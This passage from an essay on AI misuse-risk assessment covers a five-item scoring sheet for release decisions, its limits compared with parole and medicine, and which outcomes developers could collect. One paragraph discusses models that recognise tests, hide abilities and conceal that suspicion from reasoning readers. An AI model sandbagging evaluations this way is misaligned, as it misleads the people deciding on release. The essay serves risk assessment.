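| Carries out attacks in several steps | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
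| Helps novices | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Safeguards are easy to bypass | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Misuse would go unnoticed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 9 | 10.3 |

The developer fixed the release rule before anyone rated the model. An average total below 10 allows general release, a total from 10 up to 15 allows release only to vetted customers, and a total of 15 or more rules out release. Release is also ruled out if two assessors give any item a 4, whatever the total. This condition resembles the make-or-break assessments in Kahneman's protocol, and it prevents low scores on other items from offsetting one extreme danger.

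The model scores 10.3, so only vetted customers get it. The same ratings would produce the same decision next week or under a different executive. Averaging also reduces the assessors' inconsistency, though not any mistake they share. If each assessor's total varied randomly and independently by about two points, the average of three would vary by about 1.2.

Even so, 10.3 is so close to the cut-off that three other assessors might easily have scored the model below 10. The developer could test this by having a second panel rate the same evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that when organisations run this kind of check, professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable often differ by 50% or more.

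The sheet also shows where the disagreement matters. If B had given help to novices a 1, as the others did, the average total would have been 9.7 and the rule would have allowed general release. The developer can ask B for evidence, or have novices attempt an exercise with and without the model. If criminals later misuse the model, an investigator can see which ratings were wrong, which would be much harder if the three raters had each written only that the risk was "acceptable".

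Some methods add a step to bring assessors' estimates closer together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a recalibration process meant to reduce extreme differences. This helps if someone misread the question, as two of Murray and colleagues' experts did. But if B has noticed something real about novices, pressure to agree would remove the most useful estimate.

A short sheet takes less work than a full numerical model of the risk. For one ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each expert has to supply 50 best guesses, with ranges and written reasons, in each of at least two rounds. The process takes weeks or months, and by then the developer may have a newer AI model to assess.

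The sheet doesn't give a probability of harm, so a total of 10.3 out of 20 doesn't mean a 50% risk. Turning totals into probabilities would require knowing what happened with many earlier models that had similar totals. The cut-offs at 10 and 15 are therefore decisions about how much concern the developer will tolerate. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much safety work a given level of risk requires. They found no equivalent for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves how much work each level requires.

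The sheet also gives no proof that its five items are the right ones. The first two both depend on hacking skill, so the total may count the same ability twice. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be related, and that most current models treat the inputs as independent. A missing item would be a worse problem. None of the five covers a model that attacks a system without a criminal asking it to, so a model with that fault could get a low total. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company try to find faults in its safety argument. The same people could look for missing items, though they might not find them all.

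### Where the comparison with parole and medicine breaks down

AI developers have far fewer models to learn from than parole boards have prisoners. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a rule with five fitted weights would need at least 75 to 100 cases with known outcomes before it could be expected to beat equal weights. This shortage hurts fitted rules most. Developers can build an equal-weight sheet without past cases, but they need them to test it properly. The shortage affects experts somewhat less, because a person can learn a lot from one well-documented incident, though they may draw the wrong lesson from it.

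When harms are rare, a short record without any is weak evidence that an expert or a rule can predict them. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, 20 releases would pass without one 82% of the time. If the chance were 5%, they would still do so 36% of the time. After 20 releases without a disaster, an assessor who had approved them all would probably feel vindicated, and a rule that approved everything would have a perfect record.

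Changes in AI design also make both fixed rules and expert judgment less reliable, but they affect fixed rules first. Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements in AI systems can suddenly change the probability of harm. A scoring sheet written for chatbots may have no item for a model that works unsupervised for days, and a test no longer distinguishes between models once they all get the top score. An expert can take a new design into account immediately. But the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI was speeding up their own work, so an expert's adjustment may be far too large or too small, or in the wrong direction.

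Models that behave differently when tested are a more serious problem. A prisoner can act remorseful in front of a parole board but can't erase earlier convictions. For a new model, test results may be most of the record. If the model recognises a test and hides an ability, a low score is a bad sign rather than a good one. This especially harms an equal-weight rule, which depends on getting the direction of each cue right. Experts who rely on the same scores will be misled too. They have a small advantage if they can read the model's reasoning and notice that it suspects a test, but a capable model might not reveal its suspicion.

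The harms are also harder to list. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that divided possible reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, and that they can't do this for general-purpose AI. This is a problem for any rule that needs a fixed list of items. Experts have the advantage here, because someone has to think of the ways harm could happen before anyone can score them.

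AI is easier to study than parole in one respect, because testers can run the same model a hundred times from the same starting point, change one condition and count what happens. A parole board can't do this with a prisoner. The results can help people build rules and help experts make judgments, as long as the model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere.

### Outcomes to collect now

Developers could measure several of the items on the scoring sheet directly. To measure how much the model helps novices, they could give a randomly chosen half of a group of novices access to it and set everyone the same exercise on a practice network. Murray and colleagues recommend trials of this kind because experts would then have less to guess about how test scores relate to real attacks. A trial still wouldn't show how many criminals would use the model, or how well their targets would defend themselves.

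Other outcomes appear soon after release. A developer can record how long outside testers take to get past the safeguards, and how long misuse continues before staff stop it. These results would show whether the assessors' ratings of safeguards and detection were about right. A developer that withholds a model will never see any public misuse of it, which is the selective labels problem again, but it can still run the trials and hire the testers.

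Before each release, each assessor could also give probabilities for ten events with deadlines, such as outside testers bypassing a named safeguard within 30 days. Someone else should decide whether each event happened. Studies using Cooke's method typically have about ten questions. After six releases, each assessor would have 60 scored forecasts, and the developer could calculate Brier scores and check whether the assessors' most confident forecasts were right more often than the others.

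The 272 experts have already made some longer-range forecasts. Their five-year estimates can be checked in 2031 if anyone has recorded the harms in a comparable way. The experts gave separate estimates for two scenarios, in one of which governments and organisations take practical steps to reduce the risks. At most one scenario will happen, so at least half of the estimates can never be scored.

Records of real incidents are the hardest to use. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that developers publicise successes more than failures, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. The usual databases of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. It would be fairly easy to add that information to new entries, but it may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

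A record of attacks carried out without AI is just as important, because it is the baseline for estimating what AI adds. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to establish as attackers build AI into their work in ways that investigators can't easily see.
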